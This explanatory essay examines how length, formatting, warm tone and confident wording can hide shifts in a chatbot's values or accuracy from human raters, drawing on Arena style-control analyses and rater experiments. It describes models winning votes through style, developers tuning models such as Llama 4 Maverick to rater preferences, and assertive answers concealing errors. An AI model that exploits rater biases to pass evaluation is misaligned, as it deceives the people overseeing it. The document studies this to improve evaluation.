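# How style can hide changes in a model's values from human raters

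## What raters compare and what counts as a change in values

Companies that build AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new versions every few months and rely on human raters to judge whether each version improves on the last. Some raters are paid annotators or subject experts, and many are ordinary users who press a button under a response. Their judgements depend on what a response says, but also on its length, its formatting, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with them. A new version can therefore get good ratings for its style even though its values have changed, and the ratings alone would not reveal the change.

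Suppose a user has secretly run up a debt and asks a chatbot whether to tell their partner. The old version of the model advises them, in three plain sentences, to tell their partner, to do it this week and to bring the figures. The new version writes half a page. It sympathizes with how heavy the secret must feel, then lays out a repayment plan under headings. Partway through the plan, it suggests that there is no need to worry the partner if the user can clear the balance quietly. The new response looks more careful, but it gives the opposite advice about telling the partner.

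### How people rate responses

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The best-known site for this is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons over scores because they doubted that so many strangers would grade by the same standard.

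A vote of this kind ranks two responses without grading either. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human judgements, that the preferred response is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. If both responses recommended hiding the debt, one would still win. Some developers ask paid raters how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that they commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training on it, so a faint preference counts as much as a strong one.

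Absolute scores put a number on each response. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyse PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people compared up to four models' responses to the same opening prompt and scored each from 1 to 100. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of raters for an overall score from 1 to 5, based on whatever criteria they thought important, and a separate group to say whether each of ten kinds of error was present. The separate error judgements matter because an overall score hides the trade-offs behind it. A 4 for the new debt response could mean excellent advice with a clumsy layout, or clumsy advice with an excellent layout.

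Absolute judgements also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked 1.26 million Arena votes on fixed pairs of models from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change. Someone comparing this year's average score with last year's may therefore mistake pickier raters for a worse model. Showing both versions to the same people at the same time removes this problem, which is a good reason to prefer paired comparisons, but it does not reduce the influence of style.

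The simplest form of rating is a single tap, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart. The user sees one response, with nothing to compare it to. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, and the hearts are concentrated in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, so they cover a small and unusual share of what people ask. Users often give one as a friendly way of ending a conversation.

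Companies also run A/B tests, in which some users get the new version of a model and others keep the old one, and compare how the groups behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a test as a late step in reviewing an update to ChatGPT. Staff look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, alongside automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on trials by experts.

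Developers use the results to train models, to rank them, as on Arena's public leaderboard, and to help decide which version to release. In its *FAQ*, Arena invites visitors to vote on unreleased models under codenames so that votes can influence "which models move forward". The instructions given to raters can depend on the purpose. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had their raters put helpfulness to the user first when the ratings were for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A plan for hiding a debt might well win when rated for training and lose in the final evaluation.

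### From votes to scores

To turn a heap of pairwise votes into a ranking, Arena and many others use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each competitor a score and predicts how often one will beat another from the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(a-b)))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the formula gives one half. If the new version has a score of 1.4 and the old one 1.0, the difference is 0.4, exp(-0.4) is about 0.67, and the new version should win 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 60%, of its comparisons. Adding ten to both scores would not change this result, because the formula depends only on the difference between them.

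In practice the analyst infers scores from votes. If 600 of 1,000 raters prefer the new version, the estimated gap between the two versions' scores is the natural logarithm of 600/400, about 0.41. With many models, the analyst finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once, and can then predict the results for pairs that raters have rarely compared. If A scores 0.4 higher than B and B scores 0.4 higher than C, raters should prefer A to C about 69% of the time.

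The gap carries no record of the reasons. It comes to 0.41 whether the 600 raters liked the headings, the sympathy or the advice to keep quiet. (Arena does extend the formula with terms for style, a correction it calls style control.)

Developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, then use it to train another model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, yielding between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model read a prompt and a response and produced a single score. Training adjusted it until the difference between two responses' scores matched the log odds that a rater would prefer the first. The reward model could then score each new response from the model in training without a human having to read it, and the training procedure made high-scoring responses more likely. The human ratings were noisy, with two trained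 contractors agreeing 72.6% of the time.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes scoring models from scoring responses. Arena compares the same few dozen models many times, whereas in reward modelling a given response typically appears in only one comparison. A reward model therefore cannot learn the merits of each response separately. It has to learn which features shared by many responses tend to go with winning. Length and layout vary on nearly every prompt, but candour towards a partner comes up on very few, so the training data will contain little about it.

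### Style, substance and values

Style covers the features of a response that can change while its claims and advice stay the same, such as length, layout and tone. Substance is what the response claims, recommends, discloses or refuses. In the debt example, length, warmth and organisation are style, because an editor could cut the case for hiding the debt to three curt sentences, or add sympathy and headings to the advice to confess, without changing either recommendation. The recommendation is substance. The new version changed both style and substance, so it is hard to tell which change led a rater to vote for it.

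A value change is a shift between versions in what the model favours, permits or prioritises when considerations conflict. This definition leaves open whether a model holds values the way a person does. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) define an AI value as a normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response. They look for values in what the model endorses, steers the user away from and declines to do, as well as in the reasons it states. By that standard, the new version's response expresses a value even though it contains nothing against honesty, because it treats leaving the partner unaware of the debt as acceptable for the sake of a calmer month.

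One response is weak evidence of a change in values, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. A change in values shows up in how often the model gives each kind of answer. If the old version recommends disclosure in 90 of 100 conversations like this one and the new version does so in 30, the values have shifted, whatever any single pair of responses shows. Such a change isn't necessarily harmful. Some people think a debt that one can repay alone is a private matter, and a developer might have intended the shift. It becomes a problem when the people who approve the model don't know about it.

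Most prompts would not reveal a change in a model's values. A value-laden prompt is one on which two versions with different values would give different substance, so which prompts count depends on which values differ. Huang and colleagues sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and classed 44% as subjective, meaning that the response called for real interpretation and did not mainly report facts. The share that involves any particular value should be well below 44%, since advice on the tone of a cover letter, for example, is subjective but has nothing to do with candour in a marriage. Open conflict is much rarer, with Claude strongly resisting what the user wanted or valued in 3.0% of the subjective conversations.

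Masking occurs when a value change doesn't show in ratings because style influences the ratings instead or draws the rater's attention away from the change. A tally of votes can't distinguish masking from approval of the change, since raters can vote for the same response for different reasons. One rater may notice the advice to conceal and dislike it, but still vote for the response because it is kinder and better organised. Another may skim the headings and miss the advice. A third may read the advice, agree with it and vote for the response for that reason. This third case isn't masking, because the value change affects the rating and is counted as an improvement.

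Caveats, warnings and refusals are hard to classify as either style or values because they are both. Cutting the aside "Your partner may find out when you apply for a mortgage together" shortens a response, but it also removes a reason against concealment. Hosking and colleagues produced a clear case of this overlap when they tried to vary only tone. When they instructed models to respond in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%.

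Style and values are also hard to separate in measurement. In their PRISM analysis, Chen and colleagues counted caution phrases ("be careful", "seek professional help") and refusal phrases ("as an AI", "I cannot provide"), but they acknowledge that only independent annotation could establish whether the caution or refusal was appropriate. Han and colleagues found that a reward model trained on heart reactions sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, since users seldom like being refused. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly. Correcting for refusal as if it were only style would remove a real difference in safety, but it would be equally wrong to treat every "as an AI" as a moral position.

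A workable rule is that a caveat is style if the text gives the same information and advice without it, and substance if removing it would leave the reader knowing less about a risk or acting differently. In a refusal, the decision to withhold help is substance, and the apology around it is style.

### Why readers fall back on the surface

Raters can see how long a response is, but they can't directly see whether it is true or its advice is sound. Chen and colleagues apply psychology's lens model of judgment to AI responses. In this model, a judge can't observe a quality directly and infers it from visible cues, and each cue is useful only to the extent that it correlates with that quality. Among human writers, length often correlates with effort, and a firm tone with knowledge. A language model can produce a long response or a firm tone on instruction, so these cues are less reliable than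 readers are used to.

Checking the substance of a response takes work, and raters agree less about it than about more obvious features. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hosking and colleagues' raters reached 0.94 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Good judgement is even harder to check than facts, because a rater can't look up whether a particular user should confess to their partner, and the consequences appear months after the rater votes.

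The halo effect makes this problem worse. Once people form a good or bad overall impression of something, it affects how they judge its particular qualities, as the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern in an attention check, in which they sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. Such a response deserves a low mark for relevance, but the mismatch does not make its facts less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge accuracy in absolute terms. Raters still found more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched responses. The researchers suspect that a poor first impression affected the specific judgements, but they did not test this directly, and some raters may have misread the criterion.

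If the effect also works in the favourable direction, a rater who already likes the debt response's sympathy and tidy plan will tend to find its suggestion to stay silent more sensible than if the same suggestion had come in three curt sentences.

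## Length and formatting

In most settings researchers have studied, raters pick the longer of two responses more often than the shorter one, and they also tend to prefer responses with lists and bold text. The preference for length is partly sensible, since a longer response has room for more information, but raters may prefer a longer response even when its substance is worse.

### Long wrong answers against short right ones

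Wu and Aji (2023) tested this in *Style Over Substance* by planting errors in some answers and shortening others. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write six kinds of answers to 40 general-knowledge questions, such as how best to deal with stress. One kind was correct. Three contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones, or about three major ones. The last two imitated learners of English, with spelling or grammar mistakes but no factual errors. Each kind had versions of about 100 and 50 words, making twelve answers per question. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited any that lacked the intended flaws.

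The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major errors should have been easy to notice. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji paired every kind of answer with every other kind on every question, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowd workers, all in the United States and with strong records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, saw two answers side by side and chose one or declared a tie. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. A second group of 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons under the same instructions. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions.

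Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo uses the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model but a different scale, where every competitor starts at 1000 and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
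| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammar mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowd workers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which corresponds to a win rate of about 58% if a tie counts as half a win. The experts instead rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, a win rate of about 69%.

Crowd workers took 121 points off a correct answer when its length was halved, but only 66 for several major errors. Experts took off 133 points for the shorter length and 270 for the errors. On these answers, the two groups therefore differed much more over errors than over length. Across all the comparisons, though, Wu and Aji found the experts less drawn to length than any other judges. Even the experts had no clear preference between a short correct answer and a long one with several minor errors.

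People who cite this experiment often quote two other ratings, 1206 for long answers with several minor errors and 1096 for short correct ones. Those ratings came from GPT-4, not humans, and GPT-4 gave long answers with major errors only 861.

The expert ratings are rough because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of the 200 comparisons. The crowd ratings are close together, as they would be if many workers had clicked without reading, and the crowd workers agreed with the experts only slightly more often than chance. But careless clicking would pull every rating towards 1000 without lifting the longer answers above the shorter ones, so some of the workers must have been responding to length or to the detail that came with it. A rater who misses a mention of ten cups of coffee a day could just as easily miss a suggestion, halfway down a repayment plan, to keep a secret from a partner.

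### Length in everyday comparisons

Other evidence comes from large collections of votes on responses without planted errors. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected three human judgements on each of 21,690 comparisons in ten Indian languages, from native speakers who worked on their phones. The raters slightly preferred the longer response. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words, perhaps because very long responses in these languages were more likely to contain gibberish. People favoured length a little more than GPT-4 did on the same pairs, whereas in Wu and Aji's English-language test, GPT-4 favoured length more than any other judge.

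A much larger effect appears in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard run by a company that supplies training data. Its comparisons take place inside a working chat application. From time to time the application offers the user two responses to the latest message, one from the model they have been talking to and one from a rival, and asks which is better. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (A token is a word or part of a word, so 2,000 tokens come to roughly 1,500 words.)

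These raw win rates may mislead. If better models also write more, longer responses will win more often even if no rater cares about length. Scale and Arena both try to correct for this by jointly estimating the effect of style and the strength of each model.

### How style control works

Arena's correction goes back to *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by LMSYS, the research group that started the site. LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on the leaderboard, and why the Claude models ranked lower than many users thought they deserved.

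The procedure first measures each response's length in tokens and counts its headers, lists and bold passages. Models produce the last three with Markdown, a simple markup that the website displays as formatting.

For each vote and each feature, the analyst then takes the difference between the two responses and divides it by their sum:

(feature of A - feature of B)/(feature of A + feature of B)

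Dividing by the combined length of the two responses makes the difference relative. Responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, and the formula gives 20/1020, about 0.02. Responses of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20, but the formula gives 20/60, about 0.33, which better matches what a reader would notice. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their effects are comparable.

The rescaled differences enter the Bradley-Terry formula beside the models' scores:

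P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(a - b + g1·z1 + g2·z2 + g3·z3 + g4·z4)))

As before, a and b are the two models' scores. The z terms are the four style differences on this prompt, and each g is a weight, or coefficient, for how strongly that feature moves votes. A single calculation finds the scores and weights that together best fit all the votes. It can distinguish a model's strength from its wordiness because the same two models meet on many prompts, and which one writes more varies. If A does better against B on the prompts where A writes more, the calculation attributes that improvement to length. Setting every z to zero leaves a - b, the prediction for two responses of equal style.

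Suppose the new version of a model beats the old one in 60% of comparisons, a score gap of 0.41, and its responses are typically one unit longer on the rescaled measure. If the weight on length, estimated from votes across the whole leaderboard, is 0.24, length accounts for 0.24 of the 0.41 gap, leaving 0.17. At equal length, the new version should win about 54% of the time.

The weight of length is very close to 0.24. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) repeated Arena's analysis with emojis and tone added.

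| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | not included | -0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | not included | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | not included | -0.026 |
| Negative tone | not included | -0.043 |
| Very negative tone | not included | -0.003 |

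Length has a weight of 0.238, so one extra unit of length multiplies a response's odds of winning by about 1.27. Between two otherwise equal models, a response one unit longer would win about 56% of the time. One extra unit of headers would raise the win rate from 50% to just under 51%.

The coefficients for formatting are small because the calculation also includes length. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long responses tend to contain lists, so the coefficient then also reflected the effect of length.

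Controlling for style moved several models a long way on the 2024 leaderboard. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. LMSYS also lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed 6th in LMSYS's own overall table and gained one place in the separate ranking for hard prompts.

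The 2024 ranks allowed ties, which is why so many models could share sixth place. Arena now gives each model its own rank and shows the range of ranks consistent with the votes. The site still explains style control as it did in 2024, in Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. A user's complaint in *Text style control is out of sync* confirms that staff were still adding new models to the style-controlled ranking in 2026.

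Scale's version of the correction controls for the number of tokens, the number of Markdown elements and the time each response takes to load. With all three controls, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 1st to 4th and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 8th. Both wrote unusually long responses. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat moved from 2nd to 1st. OpenAI's o3 often responded without Markdown. Correcting for formatting alone lifted it from 9th to 5th, but the full set of controls returned it to 9th.

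Responses that took longer to load did better with users, other things being equal, even though loading time is not part of the text. Scale AI suspects that users take a long wait as a sign that the model is thinking hard, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

The same reservation applies to every coefficient in these analyses, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which one model shows its working, which makes its response both longer and more likely to be right. Part of the weight on length may therefore belong to correctness, in which case removing all of it would be unfair to models that write more because they explain more. Style control also can't show whether the remaining gap in scores comes from better facts or different values.

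### Tone, emojis and Llama 4 Maverick

To measure tone, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. They told it to judge only the tone, not the subject matter, so a cheerful explanation of a grim topic would count as positive.

In raw win rates, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every category except negative. Very negative responses beat both negative and neutral ones, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and prefer the response that does so more forcefully.

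The coefficients are much smaller than these win rates suggest. Very positive tone has a weight of 0.029, about an eighth of the weight on length. The raw win rates don't control for differences between the models or for other features of the responses. For example, a negative response may lose because it is unhelpful as well as cold. Emojis had almost no effect once the analysis controlled for everything else.

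xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick lost ground under the extended correction, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The Maverick entry was already controversial. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the version that Meta had released for download, and tightened its rules.

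Maverick is the clearest known case of a developer tuning a model to win raters' votes. It did worse after controlling for style and sentiment, which suggests that some of the gains from tuning came from the style and tone of its answers.

A developer can end up with a model that exploits style without tuning for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how companies privately tested model variants on Arena and reported scores selectively. A company that tries several variants and keeps the one with the most votes is selecting for whatever voters like, which, judging by the coefficients, includes length.

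### Lists, bold text and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted how often winning and losing responses in 49,865 Arena comparisons used particular kinds of formatting. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers, bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%, and exclamation marks in 18.5% and 15.8%. The difference for emojis was tiny, 0.73% against 0.62%, and the researchers concluded that people have no real preference for them. Winners were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160.

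These figures don't prove that formatting caused any of the wins, since a response with a list may also be longer or come from a better model. To isolate the effect, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of responses that were identical except for one feature, but they showed these pairs only to automated judges. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time.

They also measured how little biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer lists. A reward model trained on data with lists removed chose the version with a list 51% of the time, close to chance. When they added pairs in which the response with the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%. The mild human preference for lists on Arena could therefore become a strong one in a model trained on such votes.

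The best controlled evidence on how formatting affects human raters comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* studied five features common in AI writing. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 100 responses to exaggerate it, then rewrite the results to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with an original, keeps any other effects of GPT-4o's rewriting the same on both sides. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, where the questions were technical, the three judges were the researchers themselves.

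| Exaggerated feature | People preferring it | Reward models preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Technical jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | somewhat below the human rate |
| Vagueness | far below the reward models' rate | about 61% |

On structure, people and reward models agreed almost exactly, and both overwhelmingly chose the more structured version. (The appendix prints the wrong prompt for removing the structure, repeating the one for removing flattery. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but it leaves some doubt about what the raters saw.)

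The preference of about 90% comes from controlled pairs, which have nearly the same content and differ in little except layout. Arena's coefficients for headers and lists are close to zero, but they come from comparisons between unrelated models, which differ in many other ways and often both use some formatting. Successive versions of one model are more like the controlled pairs, at least on the many prompts where their substance is nearly the same, so a new version that has learned to use tidier lists could win a large share of those comparisons.

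### When more words help and when they don't

Raters in the Bharadwaj experiment chose the longer version only about a third of the time, whereas longer responses win on Arena and in Scale's application. Much of the difference comes from how the longer versions were made. The researchers told a model to lengthen each response without changing anything else, which in practice means padding, while a longer response in an ordinary comparison usually contains something extra. The raters also had to justify each choice in writing, and the researchers warned them that careless work would be rejected, so they probably read more closely than someone voting on a website.

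Experts can also prefer longer answers when the extra text adds content. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare pairs of paragraph-length answers. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Always picking the longer answer would have matched their choices 68% of the time.

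The same rule did much worse at predicting the choices of crowd raters in an earlier dataset from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. It matched their choices 52% of the time when one answer came from a person and the other from the system, and 57% when both came from the system. To see why, Xu and colleagues read 50 written justifications from each group. Experts cited completeness as a deciding factor twice as often as crowd raters did, and mentioned factual accuracy more often. Crowd raters cited conciseness more often and liked short, direct answers even when these left something out. The comparison is loose because the two groups judged different questions, but it is evidence against the idea that untrained raters always reward length and experts are not swayed by it. A longer answer about why people go bald may cover a cause that the shorter one misses,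 and a biologist is more likely to notice the omission.

The most recent large study finds no advantage for length. *The State of HUMAINE*, by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, covers 50,769 decisive votes from 23,707 people in Britain and the United States, up to June 2026. Each participant talked to two unnamed models about a subject of their choice and then compared them. After adjusting for the strength of the models, Prolific found that each standard deviation of extra verbosity multiplied a model's odds of winning by 0.96, a slight handicap. Each standard deviation of extra success at achieving the user's goal multiplied the odds by 1.28.

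Prolific's results may differ from Arena's partly because the two use different measurements. Arena counts tokens, while Prolific had a language model score the conversations, and that model might mark a long response as verbose only when the length seems unnecessary. Participants' comments support this distinction. They praised some models for being thorough and complained, often about the same models, of "walls of text". Prolific also sells access to human raters, so it has an interest in showing that their judgement is good, although it reports less flattering results about them too.

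Prolific found that the share of contests decided by surface appeal, which in its analysis means wordiness or flattery, had risen gradually from 6.6% towards 9%. It thinks this is because models have become more alike in quality, not more superficial. More comparisons are therefore nearly tied on substance, in its view, and a small difference in style can decide them.

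## Confident tone

A response can sound more certain without getting longer or adding formatting. "Lenders don't tell spouses about debts" makes the same claim as "I'm not sure, but I don't think lenders tell spouses about debts", but more assertively. Assertiveness is how confidently a response states its claims, whether or not they are true. Arena's style control doesn't measure it, and neither does the extended version that covers emojis and positive or negative tone. The most detailed study of how assertiveness affects raters, by Hosking and colleagues, consists of two experiments.

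### What lowers an overall score

For the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues gathered 900 texts by four language models and some human writers. The texts summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of raters scored each text overall by imagining how happy they would be to receive it. A separate group looked for errors and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Each text got four judgements of each type. The researchers averaged the overall scores and took the majority verdict on each kind of error.

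They then ran a Lasso regression, which estimates how many points each kind of error takes off the overall score and discards the kinds that add little to the prediction. Six of the ten kinds lowered the score, and refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it far less, and so did misrepresenting the prompt, as when a summary changes what the article reported.

This could mean that raters noticed factual errors and forgave them, or that they never noticed. The regression can't show which, and it depends on error marks that may be wrong. If many texts with mistakes are marked as error-free, the two groups will look too similar and the estimated penalty for a mistake will be too small. Raters also seem to have worked quickly. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of texts, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

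Raters also marked extra factual errors in the mismatched responses, which served as an attention check, and this is another reason to doubt their factual-error marks. Carelessness doesn't explain the extra errors, because raters scored the mismatched text below its partner more than 97% of the time and correctly didn't mark it down for refusal, repetition or formatting.

Asking raters to look for errors changed their overall scores, which tracked nearly every kind of error more closely than the scores from people who had never seen the list of error types.

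### Missed errors and absent errors

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone by giving five models hidden instructions, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously and with uncertainty. Two more instructions were to use simple or complex language. The 1,500 resulting texts included some written without any special instruction. Different groups of raters judged overall quality, errors, and how assertive and complex each text was.

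Raters might mark fewer errors in assertive texts because confident wording hides errors or because those texts contain fewer. To distinguish the two, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rate. Excluding refusals, the rates of factual error were as follows.

| Hidden instruction | Marked by raters | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
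| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters judged the assertive texts the most accurate and the cautious ones the least. The researchers found nearly the reverse, with about twice as many factual errors in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. Even if every error the raters marked was real, they caught 9% of the errors in assertive texts, 21% in ordinary ones and 57% in cautious ones. The cautious texts probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

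Complex language had no such effect. Raters marked about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

The researchers' own figures are rough. Their 300 examples were split over five versions, which leaves about 60 texts each, and fewer after removing refusals, so the rates for cautious and assertive texts correspond to about 6 and 14 errors. That difference could easily be partly luck, though the gap between 24.6% and 2.2% is much harder to explain by luck. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could presumably recognise an assertive text, though this would matter less for facts they could look up. If they again took the majority verdict among raters, an error that only one person in four noticed would not have counted, so individual raters may have done a little better than the table suggests.

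### Does confidence raise the score?

Across the texts, overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These are strong correlations for human judgements of text, but they don't establish that sounding confident earns a higher score. People may see good responses as more confident. The wording of the task makes this more likely, because raters answered "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" under the label "Persuasiveness", and they could reasonably call a clear, complete answer persuasive even if its tone was mild. Assertiveness and complexity also overlapped, since raters tended to see simply worded texts as less assertive.

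The hidden instructions give better evidence about cause because the researchers chose the tone. Texts written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and the cautious texts scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also produced shorter texts and many more refusals, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from tone.

A model can also score well without sounding especially sure of itself. Command 52B had the highest average quality score of the five models and was less assertive than Llama 2 13B at the same level of quality. (Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command.)

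Hosking and colleagues showed that confident wording hides factual errors, but they did not test whether it hides a change in values. In their first experiment, raters found harmful content in fewer than nine texts, or less than 1%, because requests for product descriptions and how-to guides seldom lead to any. Harmfulness had no weight in the regression, but there were too few cases to tell how much raters care about it. Hosking and colleagues dropped it from the second experiment.

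A confident tone might hide ethical errors less well than factual ones. Few people know what a lender will disclose, but most have a view on whether to deceive a partner, and they can compare the advice with that view however firmly the chatbot puts it. But the researchers found repetition, which takes no outside knowledge to spot, in 10.5% of the assertive texts, and raters marked it in only 1.2%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people read confident text less critically in general. If so, raters could also miss a firmly worded suggestion to keep quiet about the debt.

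### "I am sure" and "I am not sure"

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tests confident wording in a more controlled way. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read 40 AI answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the main experiment, the model's answer to a question stayed the same, but different participants saw it introduced with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The explanations also came in three lengths, and the shortest gave only the answer and one of these phrases.

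Each step down in stated confidence clearly lowered people's estimates, for all three models and both kinds of question. Longer explanations raised the estimates but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The score was the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about when they were likely to be wrong, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

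The researchers then kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates in these cases were closer to the truth, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better. So readers can reasonably pay attention to confident wording, provided the model uses it only when it has grounds to. But the better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answer, and chose it 82% of the time.

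The models in this study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently. The finding about readers is less likely to be out of date. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which hedging made people less confident in AI answers and less willing to accept them, but no more accurate. They seem to have discounted right and wrong answers alike. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews the same field and notes that researchers have varied how strong a hedge is, whose doubt it expresses and how much of the text it covers. Coverage matters in a long response, because a single "I'm not certain" at the top doesn't tell the reader which of twenty claims to check.

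Other signs of reliability can mislead as a firm tone can. According to research summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), explanations can make people rely on AI advice more without improving their decisions, and citations can increase trust even when the cited source gives weak support. The same paper separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what someone does with the advice. A rater's vote differs from both, since a person could trust a response less because it admits doubt and still prefer it for its honesty. Steyvers and colleagues' results therefore make a penalty for hedging in pairwise comparisons likely but don't prove it.

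### Guessing when the model doesn't know

Suppose the user with the secret debt asks whether their partner would see it in a joint mortgage application, and the model doesn't know. One version of the model admits this and suggests asking the lender. Another picks the more likely answer and states it as fact. They differ in tone, but also in how much they value candour about not knowing, because the second puts having something to offer ahead of admitting ignorance.

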